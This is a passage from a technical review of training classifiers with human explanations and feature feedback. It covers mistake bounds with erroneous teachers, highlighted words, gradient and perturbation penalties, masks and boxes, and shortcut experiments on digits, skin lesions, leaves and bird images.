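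If every label has only one group, a randomised algorithm achieves an expected bound of $2m(m-1)+6k$. The learner can then identify the rule to repair from the label, so it can remove one bad condition instead of the whole rule. The table gives the bounds for ten groups. The first row is for 21 features, as in the animal collection, and the second allows for all exceptions resembling one another.

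| Algorithm | No exceptions | 5 exceptions | 100 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with extra groups for exceptions | 100 | 13,225 | 4,452,100 |
| Dasgupta and Sabato | 110 | 915 | 111,210 |
| Sabato | 90 | 140 | 1,090 |
| Sabato, one group per label | 180 | 210 | 780 |

These are worst-case limits, and actual runs may go much better. They allow for many kinds of exception, including malicious answers, and count each one only once, but they require exceptions to be rare. With ten groups, each exception can add ten mistakes, so if one round in ten is an exception, Sabato's general bound no longer rules out a mistake in every round. A teacher who habitually makes an error could easily exceed that rate. Repeated errors are especially harmful to Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm, whose bound for 100 exceptions falls from 111,210 mistakes to 13,200 if no two exceptions raise the same false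 objection to a rule.

Sabato also considers examples that arrive at random from a fixed source. There, another algorithm's mistake rate approaches the exception rate itself, so if 2% of examples were exceptions, the algorithm would eventually make mistakes on about 2% of examples. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Sabato leaves open whether an efficient one exists.

Bar Oz and colleagues drop the assumption about groups and allow any set of possible teachers. Let $d$ now be the largest number of mistakes the best algorithm can make when the teacher never breaks the protocol. Their robust version runs that algorithm and restarts it each time it makes $d+1$ mistakes. At least one exception must have occurred in each run that ends in a restart, so there are at most $k$ restarts and at most $(k+1)d+k$ mistakes in total.

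Bar Oz and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better for every set of teachers. For some sets, even a randomised learner makes an expected $(k+1)d-k-2$ mistakes or more in the worst case. With $d=10$ and $k=5$, the upper limit is 65 and the lower limit is 53. The proof uses a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into parts. The teacher's answers reveal the true labelling only after the learner has cited the same example in $d$ mistaken rounds, and nothing about it before then. An exception can introduce a mislabelled example, and the learner may make $d$ mistakes citing it before finding out that the answers about it are useless.

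With labels alone, $k$ wrong labels add roughly $k$ mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. An error in feature feedback can therefore cause many more mistakes than an error in a label. Good feedback can make an even larger difference by preventing mistakes. In one of Bar Oz and colleagues' examples, every input is an endless list of yes-or-no answers, and the label is the answer to one unknown question. An adversary can force a learner that sees only labels to make a mistake in every round, whereas a learner with feature feedback makes one mistake, the teacher names the question, and the learner is right from then on. This works only if the teacher names the question that decides the label. A real teacher might name one whose answer merely happens to differ between the two examples, and a learner that trusted it could go on making mistakes forever.

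### How many labels highlighted words can save

Highlighting a word is less precise than naming a feature. Someone who highlights "filibuster" in an article about politics probably doesn't mean that only this rare word matters. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, treat the word as a pointer to one or more topics, which are collections of words that tend to occur together. Clicks on images are also ambiguous, since a click on a robin's breast could refer to several features of different sizes. According to *Where Not to Learn* (2026), aligning models with clicks and boxes remains hard partly because models' internal representations often differ from human perception.

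In Poulis and Dasgupta's model, each document is a mixture of topics. Some topics predict a label and others are ambiguous. The document gets its label from one of its predictive topics, chosen at random in proportion to the topic's share of the document. The learner must work out which label belongs to which topic. With labels alone, even finding an assignment that could have produced the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

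Highlights reduce the problem to counting votes. When an annotator labels a document and highlights words, the software adds one vote for that label to each topic the words indicate. Once a topic has enough votes, the software assigns it every label that has at least a fraction $\lambda$ of them. If all predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents needed grows in proportion to the number of predictive topics and to the logarithm of the total number of topics times the number of labels. Adding many irrelevant topics therefore increases the number of documents needed only slightly.

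The proof allows for substantial random error. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the right label must receive at least 60% of a predictive topic's votes on average, and no wrong label may receive more than 15%. So up to 40% of the votes can be wrong if the wrong votes are spread over several labels. The annotator also must not systematically avoid any informative topic.

Poulis and Dasgupta's small study with five annotators shows how people can break the first condition. The annotators labelled 50 messages from five newsgroups and chose words they thought indicated the group. For four of the groups, the chosen words predicted the group better than the words they did not choose. For medicine, a message containing a chosen word belonged to the group with an average probability of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for the other words. For items on sale, the figures were 0.63 and 0.76, because some annotators confused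 these messages with ones about cars or computer graphics. Collecting more votes from a confused annotator would not correct this error.

The theorem also requires far more feedback than the experiments used. For a collection of 20 newsgroups with 200 topics and $\lambda = 0.1$, it requires about 680 votes per topic to keep the chance of any mislabelled topic below 5%, whereas two votes were enough to label a topic in the experiments. Poulis and Dasgupta simulated the highlights on six text collections and found that a few predictive words helped considerably when there were few labelled documents, but helped less as labels accumulated. When the simulated annotator also highlighted weakly predictive words, learning was faster at first but somewhat worse once labels were plentiful. These broader highlights resemble a coarse mask, which suggests that coarse masks are most useful when labels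 are scarce.

Poulis and Dasgupta also analyse linear classifiers, which give every word a weight. Training normally penalises large weights so that the classifier doesn't fit accidents in the data, and they weaken this penalty by a factor $c$ for highlighted words. A standard bound on the gap between the error in training and the error on new documents then contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\lVert x_o\rVert^2}{c} + \lVert x_R\rVert^2\Big)}$$

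where $n$ is the number of documents, $x_R$ is the part of a document's word vector that consists of relevant words, and $x_o$ is the rest. Suppose the relevant words account for a tenth of the vector's squared length and $c$ is 20. The sum in brackets falls from 1 to 0.145, which tightens the bound as much as collecting about seven times as many documents.

The proof assumes that the highlights cover every word the ideal classifier uses. If annotators miss words that carry a tenth of that classifier's squared weight, the same derivation shows that highlighting helps only about as much as having two and a half times as many documents. Incomplete highlighting is normal, as the film-review annotators showed, so the smaller figure is more realistic.

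### Why a small gradient is not enough

As the earlier classifier with two inputs showed, a model can have small gradients for an input and still use it. A gradient penalty can miss a shortcut completely. Suppose $s$ is the amount of snow in a picture, from 0 to 1, and every training picture has either no snow or full snow. Let the model's output be $3s^2 - 2s^3$, which is 0 without snow and 1 with full snow. Its derivative, $6s - 6s^2$, is 0 in both cases, so the penalty is zero on every training picture, although the output depends only on snow.

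*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* proves a theorem about a Gaussian process with one relevant and one irrelevant input. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the data. Here the data also specify that the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point. The theorem shows that changing the irrelevant input still changes the prediction, by at least an amount that depends on how quickly the functions can vary. Making all the functions very smooth reduces this effect but also limits how closely the model can follow the relevant input.

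The paper instead adds to the objective the highest classification loss that any change to the marked pixels, up to a chosen size, can cause. Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so one version searches for it with repeated gradient steps. Another version passes a range of possible values for each marked pixel through the network and calculates an upper limit on the loss. In the snow example, removing or adding all the snow would flip the prediction, so this training would expose the shortcut that the gradient penalty missed. A companion theorem limits how much the irrelevant input can still affect the prediction. This limit approaches zero as the training comes to cover all possible values of that input, without requiring extra smoothness.

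A linear model trained with random changes to the irrelevant features shows why it is hard to make a model ignore irrelevant pixels when there are many of them. Before the changes, each irrelevant feature equals the label, and the single relevant feature equals the label plus noise. With a noise variance of 0.1, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.91 when there is one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 when there are 100. Random changes to 100 features largely cancel out, so the average of those features still predicts the label reliably.

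The experiments compared the methods on four image collections with known shortcuts: digits, leaves, skin lesions and photographs from ImageNet. The digits appeared next to a patch that revealed the label. Models had to detect disease in the leaves, and the laboratory background was informative. Half of the benign skin lesions had a coloured patch beside them. For the digits, leaves and skin lesions, the table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images.

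| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The combination worked best on the digits, where half of every image was irrelevant. The leaf test favours any method that ignores the background, because the researchers had replaced the background with a uniform colour. On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%, a drop that the worst-group figure does not show. With both methods, the figures were 69.6% and 70.4% respectively.

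For the ImageNet photographs, the paper gives models a higher score the less they depend on irrelevant regions. The score was 47.9 with labels only, 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with the search and 65.0 with both. Average accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty, but only to 94.6% with both.

All of this assumes that the marked pixels are irrelevant, and the paper leaves incomplete annotations to future work. If a mark covered part of a lesion by mistake, training would teach the model to ignore that part, and a method that enforces masks more effectively would make the model ignore it more completely.

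### Masks that include too much or too little

In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that better masks lead to better models. They compare an unguided model that can use the whole image, a perfectly guided model that uses the whole object and nothing else, and an overly strictly guided model that uses only part of the object.

Their first lemma states that the perfectly guided model's output changes less than the unguided model's when the background changes and the object stays the same. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The lemma assumes that the guided model has almost no gradient with respect to the background, but the snow example shows that a zero gradient on the training images does not guarantee a stable output.

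Another lemma, which is wrong as printed, limits how much the squared error can grow between training and test data. If the mix of labels stays the same, the limit is four times the difference between the model's average predictions on the two sets. Suppose waterbirds have the label 1 and landbirds −1, both are equally common, and the model looks only at the background. Every bird is on its usual background in training and on the opposite one in the test. The average prediction is 0 on both sets, so the limit is 0, but the squared error rises from 0 to 4. The argument works if one instead compares each bird on its two backgrounds and averages the sizes of the changes in prediction, so the conclusion that a model is safer if it ignores the background still holds.

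A final lemma shows that, on data like the training data, the best model using the whole object has an error no higher than the best model using only part of it, and strictly lower if the missing part contains extra information about the label. A mask that cuts off a bird's bill can therefore reduce accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the background, so with unlimited data, an unguided model can do at least as well as a perfectly guided one as long as the shortcut holds. The lemmas therefore give no reason to expect guidance to help on ordinary test images. They also do not rank the masks that people actually draw, which often both cut off part of the object and include some background.

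Hong and colleagues' method, ALIGN, uses no human masks. It alternates between training a small network to produce masks and training the classifier. The mask network learns to keep the regions that make the classifier confident in the right class and leave out the rest. The classifier then trains with a guidance loss that compares its Grad-CAM map with the mask.

A preliminary experiment compared ALIGN's masks with ones from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a predecessor of SAM 3 that is given no information about the classification task. Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside each mask and gave the images to classifiers they had already trained. Accuracy was higher with ALIGN's masks. This shows that SAM's masks removed more of what the classifiers needed or kept more of what misled them, but the experiment did not test whether training with SAM's masks harms a model. ALIGN's masks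 also had an advantage, because ALIGN was trained to produce masks that preserve what a classifier uses.

A separate experiment did vary the masks during training. It used four collections of everyday photographs, plus wildlife pictures from four camera locations. One comparison used each pixel's brightness, which has no particular connection to the object, as the mask. The table gives accuracy in percent.

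| Images | No guidance | SAM masks | Brightness | ALIGN masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 |
| Location 46 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 |
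| Location 100 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 |

Hong and colleagues write that SAM and brightness masks improved on training without guidance, but by their own accuracy figures, SAM masks did worse than no guidance on six of the eight sets and by 0.7 points on average. This is some evidence that poor masks can harm training, though differences this small may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether Hong and colleagues ran a separate test of training without guidance, because all their results for it, including those for measures other than accuracy, are identical to the results they report elsewhere for a competing method called DRE.

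Brightness masks beat SAM masks on six of the eight sets, which suggests that accuracy does not depend mainly on how well the mask fits the object. ALIGN's masks did best on six sets, but the benefit may come partly from training the masks and the classifier together.

The test images in this experiment came from the same source as the training images, but the lemmas predict that the background matters most when the source changes. Hong and colleagues also tested that case, by training on one photograph collection and testing on the others. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight of twelve pairings, but Hong and colleagues did not compare good and bad masks in these tests.

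## Experiments with a known shortcut

The most direct way to test whether annotations help is to train on data with a known shortcut. Researchers either insert a shortcut themselves or choose a dataset where one has already been found. They mark either the shortcut or everything except the object as irrelevant, then train one model with these annotations and another with labels only. They compare the two on a test set where the shortcut no longer predicts the correct label. They also train a third model on data without the shortcut to estimate how much accuracy the annotations could recover.

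Some shifted tests are harder than others. Suppose a classifier of ten digits relies entirely on a patch that reveals the digit during training. It will be right about 10% of the time if the test patches are random, and never if they always match a different digit. Accuracies from different tests are therefore hard to compare directly.

Researchers who know the shortcut can mark it exactly and completely and can tune their training on images where it no longer works, which a developer usually cannot do.

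### Handwritten digits with a decoy patch

Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They added a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch to a random corner of every image. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9, but was random in the test images. Because they had placed the patches themselves, they knew exactly which 16 of the 784 pixels to mark as irrelevant, and they marked them in every training image.

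The small network was 96% accurate on the original digits. When it was trained on the patched digits using only the labels, it reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. Adding the gradient penalty on the marked pixels restored test accuracy to 96%.

Ross and colleagues also restored the original accuracy without anyone marking the patches, in one round of retraining. They trained one model, found the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained a second model with those pixels marked as irrelevant. Someone would still have to recognise that the second model was better, but on these digits a person's marks added little to what the first model's attribution map already showed.

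Later researchers repeated the experiment with other networks and penalties. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, and Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the grey corner patch. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* made the task harder with a decoy that fills half the image and swaps sides with the digit at random. In the test, the decoy always matches a digit other than the one shown. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

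| Experiment | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Best other penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 55 | 96 | – |
| Rieger and colleagues | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Ghitu and colleagues | 63.9 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* | 15.1 | 72.5 | 96.9 |

With a small patch in a corner, almost any penalty works. With the larger, moving decoy, the gradient penalty still helps a lot but scores 24 points below the best method. The researchers chose their settings for that experiment using images with the same misleading decoys as the test images.

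Rieger and colleagues also tested a shortcut that no region mark can separate from the object. They gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. A network trained with labels only was right 0.2% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, and the gradient penalty made no difference. They got better results with a general rule in place of marks. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so they penalised the contribution of single pixels but not of larger groups. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, well above guessing but still poor for such an easy task.

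### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The next shortcut arose by accident. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions for training cancer classifiers. About half of the photographs of benign lesions show a colourful patch, such as a sticking plaster, but no photographs of cancers do. A classifier can therefore learn that a patch means "benign". Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 photographs of lesions whose diagnosis was certain, of which 2,282 showed cancers.

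The masks were generated by software rather than drawn by hand. The software divided each photograph into segments of similar colour, and a rule then picked out those whose colour differed strongly from light skin. The penalised model gave less attribution to patches whose colour was far from skin tones, perhaps because those were easier to identify. On darker skin, the same rule would presumably mark skin as well as patches.

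Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, which splits the model's score into the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and the contribution of everything else. For example, if the score is twice the patch signal plus three times the lesion signal, and the signals are 1 and 2, the patch contributes 2 and the rest contributes 6. In a neural network, the method repeats the split at every layer, so that the two parts always add up to the layer's output. The guidance loss pushes the patch's contribution towards zero. The method computes the contributions during the forward pass, which avoids second derivatives. It also lets developers freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and adjust only the last ones, as Rieger and colleagues did here.

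The shifted test consisted of the test photographs without patches. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. F1 combines the share of cancers that the model finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patched photographs left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
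| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The improvement is much smaller than on the digits, partly because half of the benign photographs have no patch, so the labels-only model also had to learn something about lesions. Leaving the patched photographs out of the training set achieved about half of the improvement, and this requires finding them but not marking anything. The remaining gap of 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1 is not much larger than the variation between runs.

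The gradient penalty may have performed poorly partly because of its training settings. It needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better values.

When *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* repeated the comparison with a smaller network trained from scratch, contextual decomposition did less well. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 72.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 62.2%, much as it did with the gradient penalty. Part of the fall is expected because no cancer photograph has a patch, so a labels-only model can classify cancers correctly by treating the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer.

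The average across the two kinds of unpatched photograph was 67.8% with labels only, 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 67.2% with contextual decomposition. Both penalties changed the average little and mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Searching for the worst change to the patch raised the average slightly, to 68.6%, and combining this search with the gradient penalty raised it to 70.0%.

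The photographs also contained a shortcut that nobody had marked. Doctors often lay a ruler next to a lesion they believe is cancerous, to show its size. In a rough count by Rieger and colleagues, 13% of the cancer photographs and 5% of the benign ones showed some kind of measure. The networks learned to use the ruler both with and without the penalty on patches. Ghitu and colleagues warn that a model made to ignore one shortcut may rely more heavily on another.

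### Training on ten to a thousand images

Annotations might help more when there are few examples, because a small training set is compatible with more wrong rules. Ross and colleagues found some support for this using images of five by five pixels. When they marked everything except the four corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, while a network trained only on labels needed almost 10,000. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until there were enough images. This annotation rules out the easy rule without showing which pixels matter for the harder one.

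In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) concentrated on marks that show the relevant feature. They used three tasks with two classes each. The first was to tell triangles pointing up from triangles pointing down. The second was to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. The third was to tell photographs of indigo buntings from photographs of blue grosbeaks, two similar blue birds that differ mainly in beak size. The marks were small rectangles over the tip and base of the triangle, the point or curve of the head, or the beak.

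Their method alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. The second blanks out everything outside the marked region, passes the remaining fragment through the network's early layers, and adjusts one extra layer to bring the whole image's features closer to the fragment's. The method uses no attribution map, so it does not depend on whether such a map is faithful.

To test whether models learned a shortcut, Tao and Shokri added a small square to every training image. The square's position indicated the class in the drawings, and its colour did so in the bird photographs. The squares never covered a marked region, and the test images had no squares. All training images had marks, and the table gives test accuracy in percent after training with and without the squares.

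| Images | Labels only, no squares | Marks, no squares | Labels only, squares | Gradient penalty, squares | Marks, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | 59.4 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 83.7 | 90.3 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| 10 triangles | 59.5 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| 100 triangles | 68.7 | 87.4 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 78.4 |
| 60 birds | 68.4 | 86.0 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 |

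The marks raised accuracy in every row, but not always by protecting the model from the squares. On the bird photographs, the squares did not lower the labels-only model's accuracy, so they can't explain why it was 18 points less accurate than the model trained with marks. The reason is probably that 60 photographs are too few for it to learn to find the beak. The squares did the most harm with 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, where they lowered the labels-only model's accuracy by almost 24 points. The marks recovered 13 points, but the model was still less accurate than one trained on clean drawings without marks.

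On most of these sets, the gradient penalty did no better than training on labels alone, although it had worked on the decoy digits. Tao and Shokri suggest that the classification loss and the guidance loss can pull the weights in opposite directions. The kind of mark may also explain the result. If only the point of a fox's head counts as relevant, penalising everything else also discourages the model from using the rest of the head.

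Tao and Shokri estimate that a label costs 1.2 cents on a crowdsourcing service and a mark another 3.6 cents. An image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label, so marks save money only if they reduce the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. With 50 marked images of foxes and cats, the model was about as accurate as with 500 labelled ones, and the marked set cost $2.40 instead of $6. With 500 marked drawings, it was slightly less accurate than with 1,500 labelled ones, and the marked set cost $24 instead of $18. This calculation treats the images as free. For a rare disease, where more images may not exist, marks could be worth buying even when the marked set costs more than a larger set with only labels.

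When one class was nine times as common as the other, marking only images of the rare class still helped. In a set of 50 drawings, that meant marking five.

### Penalising gradients around each image

In the earlier snow example, the gradient penalty missed the shortcut because the slope was zero both without snow and with full snow, although it was 1.5 halfway between them. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient that can result from changing the marked pixels by up to a chosen amount. If that amount is at least one half, the penalty detects the snow.

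Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so they tried three approximations. The first, which needs the least computation, makes random changes to the marked pixels and takes the largest gradient that results. The second searches step by step for the change that produces the largest gradient. The third passes a range of values for each marked pixel through the network to calculate a limit that the gradient provably cannot exceed.

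Ghitu and colleagues tested the approximations on the decoy digits and on small skin images with a coloured patch inserted in one corner. They also used the ISIC lesions and the leaf photographs from *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, where the shortcuts arose naturally. Software produced the masks for all four datasets. In the ISIC collection, only the benign lesions with patches had masks, and these were less than half of the images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images. Its third row is the earlier method that combines a guaranteed limit on the loss with the gradient penalty.

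| Training | Digits | Skin images, inserted patch | ISIC lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Limit on the loss and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Worst gradient, random changes | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Worst gradient, search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Worst gradient, guaranteed limit | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

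The benefit of the plain gradient penalty shrinks from 63 points on the digits to 11 and 12 points on the two collections with natural shortcuts. The new penalties do better on those two collections, but not reliably. Random changes gave the best result on the lesions and one of the worst on the leaves, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. The guaranteed limit beat the earlier combination by less than a point on the lesions, with a standard deviation of nine points. Its accuracy also fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and they report no results with it for larger networks.

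The gain from random changes on the lesions seems more reliable than the earlier gains. Average accuracy across the three groups of photographs rose from 82.0% to 87.3%, so the model did not merely make fewer errors on benign lesions by making more on cancers. With the gradient penalty, the same average fell to 72.5%.

The same design works for text, where a mask can mark a shortcut word exactly. Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. Each test review contained one of the two words at random. With labels only, the model was right half the time, no better than guessing. The gradient penalty raised accuracy to 71.4%, and the search for the worst gradient raised it to 86.8%. Rieger and colleagues tried a rarer shortcut, which affected about 2% of the training data. They made "she" appear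 only in positive sentences and "he" only in negative ones. On test sentences with these pronouns, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

### Fewer masks and more weight decay

Ghitu and colleagues found that weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, may explain some of the improvement attributed to masks. They removed the masks from more and more of the decoy digits and kept all other settings the same. The methods that used weight decay kept almost the same accuracy however few masks remained, but changing the amount of weight decay made a large difference. Large weights let a model respond strongly to a small patch, so penalizing them reduces the decoy's influence even if nobody has marked it.

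The first two rows of their table are hard to interpret because the labels-only models had no weight decay. The jump from 22.4% to 85.4% on the digits therefore combines the effect of weight decay with that of the masks. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem in the original experiment by using the same weight penalty with and without marks, and accuracy still rose from 55% to 96%.

The method that guarantees a limit on the gradient does seem to depend on the masks. Ghitu and colleagues used it to train a model on the digits without weight decay, and accuracy collapsed only when they removed every mask. They conclude that marking 20% of the training images can be enough. On the harder task of skin images with inserted patches, most methods lost a little accuracy as the number of masks fell.

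Ghitu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the masks. Enlarging them did the most harm, because a mask of irrelevant pixels then also covers part of the digit or lesion. Shrinking them had little effect. The researchers recommend prioritizing the quality of masks over their number.

### Everyday photographs

Researchers often cannot build a test without the shortcut for ordinary photographs, such as those in Salient ImageNet, which has human-approved masks of relevant and irrelevant regions. Ghitu and colleagues compared how strongly models reacted to noise in the two kinds of region. Their score, which is higher when a model depends less on irrelevant regions, was 48.5 with labels only, 51.6 with the gradient penalty and 68.5 with the search for the worst gradient. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 99.1% both with labels only and with the search. With the search, the annotations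 therefore reduced dependence on irrelevant regions without lowering accuracy on these photographs, but the researchers did not measure accuracy with the irrelevant regions changed. Rao and colleagues found that even a few coarse boxes can reduce reliance on a shortcut.

Satriani and colleagues used 1,830 photographs from COCO for their gender classifier, each showing one person, half labelled male and half female. The exact outlines of the people also came from COCO. In each round of training, the software selected five photographs, either ones the model was uncertain about or ones it classified correctly with high confidence. The researchers tried CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two in 22 settings.

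With labels only, accuracy was 74.6%. It was lower in 20 of the 22 guided settings, by up to 12 points. Yet the localisation score, which measures how well the attribution map agrees with the annotated region, improved in 18 of them. CAIPI with five altered copies of each high-confidence photograph had the best localisation score. The overlap between its maps and the outlines rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy was only 66.1%.

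A loss of accuracy here does not prove that guidance made the models worse. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a model could lose accuracy because it stopped using the background, as intended. Only a shifted test could distinguish this from damage to what the model had learned about people.

CAIPI with one copy of each uncertain photograph improved accuracy the most, to 75.4%, but the gain may be only one more photograph classified correctly. Satriani and colleagues say the test set has 257 photographs, but the baseline and CAIPI accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 118, not 257. Subtracting their stated training, validation and test sets from the total also leaves 118 photographs.

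Satriani and colleagues also report that errors became more evenly divided between men and women. In the setting with the best localisation score, the share of errors that concerned women fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But there were more errors overall. Photographs of misclassified women rose from about 14% to 18% of the test set, and photographs of misclassified men from about 12% to 16%.

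## Experiments that degrade the annotations on purpose

Some researchers test how much annotation error a method tolerates by corrupting good annotations in a controlled way and retraining the model. Others use annotations that are imperfect from the start, such as outlines people drew quickly or masks a weak model produced.

Bad annotations can lower accuracy, or they can lower the localisation score because the attribution map moves off the right region. The two measures do not always fall together, and some of the clearest results on robustness are for localisation only.

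### Boxes that are too large

Rao and colleagues trained classifiers on PASCAL VOC with boxes enlarged by 10%, 25% or 50%. Enlarging both sides of a box by 50% more than doubles its area, and most of the added area is background. They kept the original boxes for the test images, so a model that had learned to use the added margin would get a lower localisation score.

Two scores measured localisation. The first is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, which is also what the Energy loss maximises. The second, intersection over union, turns the map into a highlighted region and divides the area it shares with the box by the total area the two cover together.

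Models guided with the Energy loss kept almost the same scores even with boxes 50% too large, while models guided with the L1 loss got steadily worse as the boxes grew. The same pattern appeared in three types of network. It follows from the formulas, because the L1 loss is lowest when attribution fills the box, while the Energy loss is the same wherever in the box the attribution falls. Rao and colleagues also checked the test images that had exact object outlines and found that, within the box, the Energy loss kept more of the attribution on the object.

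Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this work on COCO in *“Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations” – A Reproducibility Study*, training each model once. The Energy loss again worked with boxes 50% too large. With the L1 loss, the guided models began to fall below the unguided one in both localisation and classification when boxes were 25% too large. The researchers could not check the intersection-over-union results because the original code lacked the thresholds for turning maps into regions.

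Neither team enlarged the boxes on Waterbirds, where a larger box would include more of the shortcut. Localisation stayed stable on ordinary photographs, but this does not show whether an oversized box still protects a model from a shortcut next to the object.

The tolerance also applies only to marks of relevant regions. Enlarged masks did the most harm in the tests of Ghitu and colleagues because an oversized "ignore this" mark rules out part of the evidence, whereas an oversized "use this" mark allows some background.

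### Boxes on one image in a hundred

Annotators can also save time by marking fewer images. Rao and colleagues trained with boxes on only 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images, or 25 images. Because so few images contributed to the guidance loss, they raised λ by a factor of up to 100 to maintain the guidance loss's share of the total.

The share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, while F1, the measure of classification performance, fell by 0.3 points. Intersection over union rose by only 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5 points. Annotating 10% of the images with boxes gave results about as good as annotating all of them. Sauter and colleagues found the same tendency on COCO, though less clearly. With 10% of the images annotated, their models gained more in localisation and lost more in classification than expected from the trend.

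Even with complete annotations, better localisation usually came with a somewhat lower F1. Some networks improved on both measures, in one case by 7.2 points in localisation and 1.4 points in F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the test images came from the same source as the training images. If bicycles usually appear with people in those images, then people are still a useful clue to bicycles in the test, and a guided model can't use that clue.

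Some of that background is also legitimate evidence. Sauter and colleagues picked six photographs in which the surroundings seemed necessary and showed people each one, first cropped to one object and then whole. People changed their answer 99 times after seeing the whole picture, and 80% of those changes were from wrong to right.

Guidance should raise accuracy on a shifted test. Rao and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, with boxes on a random 1% of the training images. They chose when to stop training using images in which the shortcut still held, so they used no information about the test that a developer would lack. Their main results are for B-cos networks, which are built so that the attribution map gives each pixel's exact contribution to the output. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. Sauter and colleagues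 had to rewrite the code for this experiment, and their single runs gave similar figures: 40.5% without guidance, 55.0% with the Energy loss and 52.1% with the L1 loss.

The B-cos networks did even worse on landbirds on water than on waterbirds on land, which Rao and colleagues call the worst group, according to the paper's supplement. The table gives accuracy in percent for these networks and for an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Guidance acted on the attribution map either at the pixels or at the network's last convolutional layer.

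| Network and guided layer | Guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, pixels | L1 | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 |
| B-cos, pixels | Energy | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary | None | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, pixels | L1 | 46.1 | 51.1 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary, pixels | Energy | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, last layer | L1 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 77.8 |
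| Ordinary, last layer | Energy | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

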